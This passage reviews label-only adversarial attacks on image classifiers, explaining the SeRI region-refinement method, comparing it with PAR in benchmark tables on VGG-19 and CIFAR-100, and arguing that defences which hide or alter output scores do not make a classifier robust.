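A smaller g means that a pattern of noise causes an error at a lower strength. An attacker can compare two patterns without finding the exact g of either. If only one of them causes an error at a given strength, that one normally has the smaller g. Wang, Zuo and colleagues based the label-only attack in *ADBA* on such comparisons.

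SeRI, by Wang, uses them to find sensitive regions. It starts from noise that another label-only attack has found and treats the whole image as one region.

1. Select the region that contains the most noise by L2 norm.
2. Make one copy of the noise with this region weakened to 0.2 times its strength, and another with it strengthened to 1.8 times. Rescale both copies to the original total norm.
3. Compare the copies with the original by their labels, and keep the pattern with the smallest g.
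4. Split the region into four and repeat.

Because of the rescaling, each test checks where the noise should go. If two regions hold noise with norms of 3 and 4, the total norm is 5. Weakening the noise in the second region and rescaling the total back to 5 changes the norms to 4.83 and 1.29. If g falls, the first region was the better place for the noise.

An earlier method, Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR), also works from coarse patches to fine ones. Shi, Han and colleagues designed it to reduce the noise patch by patch, based on how much noise each patch holds and how sensitive the patch is (*Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, 2021). SeRI can also strengthen the noise in a region.

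SeRI reserves 20% of the query budget for this refinement, and each round takes about four queries, according to Wang. A budget of 2,000 queries therefore allows about 100 rounds, and a budget of 10,000 allows about 500. The table shows the L2 norm of the noise (lower is better) on VGG-19 with ImageNet images, for two label-only attacks alone and with each refinement.

| Attack | Queries | Alone | With PAR | With SeRI |
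|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA, untargeted | 2,000 | 8.18 | 6.65 | 6.47 |
| HSJA, untargeted | 10,000 | 3.39 | 3.08 | 2.85 |
| CGBA, untargeted | 2,000 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 2.92 |
| CGBA, untargeted | 10,000 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| HSJA, targeted | 2,000 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 48.3 |
| HSJA, targeted | 10,000 | 33.7 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| CGBA, targeted | 2,000 | 77.4 | 58.3 | 53.0 |
| CGBA, targeted | 10,000 | 40.2 | 23.1 | 21.1 |

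SeRI reduces the norm by 16% to 25% in the untargeted tests and by 32% to 48% in the targeted ones. Most of this gain comes from searching by region, since PAR also does this and achieves much of the same reduction. SeRI's lead over PAR in these tests is at most 9%, and in one row PAR is better. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with 2,000 queries, SeRI lowered HSJA's norm from 3.26 to 2.08, compared with 2.59 for PAR. With 10,000 queries, the norms were nearly equal, at 1.13 for SeRI and 1.18 for PAR.

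These gains are likely because label-only attacks leave a lot of useless noise behind. *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* reports that, with few queries, such attacks get reliable guidance for only a small set of important pixels, and the guidance for the rest is mostly random.

A SeRI region weight measures how well one particular pattern of noise works in that region compared with elsewhere, whereas occlusion scores do not depend on the noise the attacker plans to use. SeRI's weights therefore avoid SPARC's mismatch between hiding a region and adding noise to it.

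SeRI's weights can only scale existing noise up or down, so SeRI cannot reverse noise that has the wrong sign or add noise to a region that has none. It also needs a successful perturbation to start from, whereas SPARC can score a clean image.

### Hidden scores do not make a classifier robust

All three defences return the same label as the unprotected network for every image, so the same images fool the network with or without a defence. Transfer attacks and label-only attacks do not use the target's scores, so they succeed exactly as often as before. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both acknowledge that their defences do not stop label-only attacks.

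An untargeted attacker may lose little by switching from scores to labels. Random Logit Scaling held Square Attack to a success rate of 12.3% on ResNet-50 at an L2 limit of 5. On VGG-19, CGBA, which uses only labels, reached a norm of 3.91 with 2,000 queries. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that an attacker who ignored the altered scores could do far better than one who trusted them. Targeted attacks that use only labels did much worse, with noise that stayed around four times the limit of 5 even with SeRI and 10,000 queries.

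A larger noise limit also makes the unchanged classifier easier to attack. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the L∞ limit to 0.1, Square Attack's success rate on the defended ResNet-50 rose from 48.5% to 86.9%, even with the wider range of m.

Adversarial training, by contrast, changes which images the network gets wrong. To measure robustness, a researcher should therefore attack the network without the altered scores, using gradients where possible, and report separately how many more queries an attacker needs when the defence is in place.
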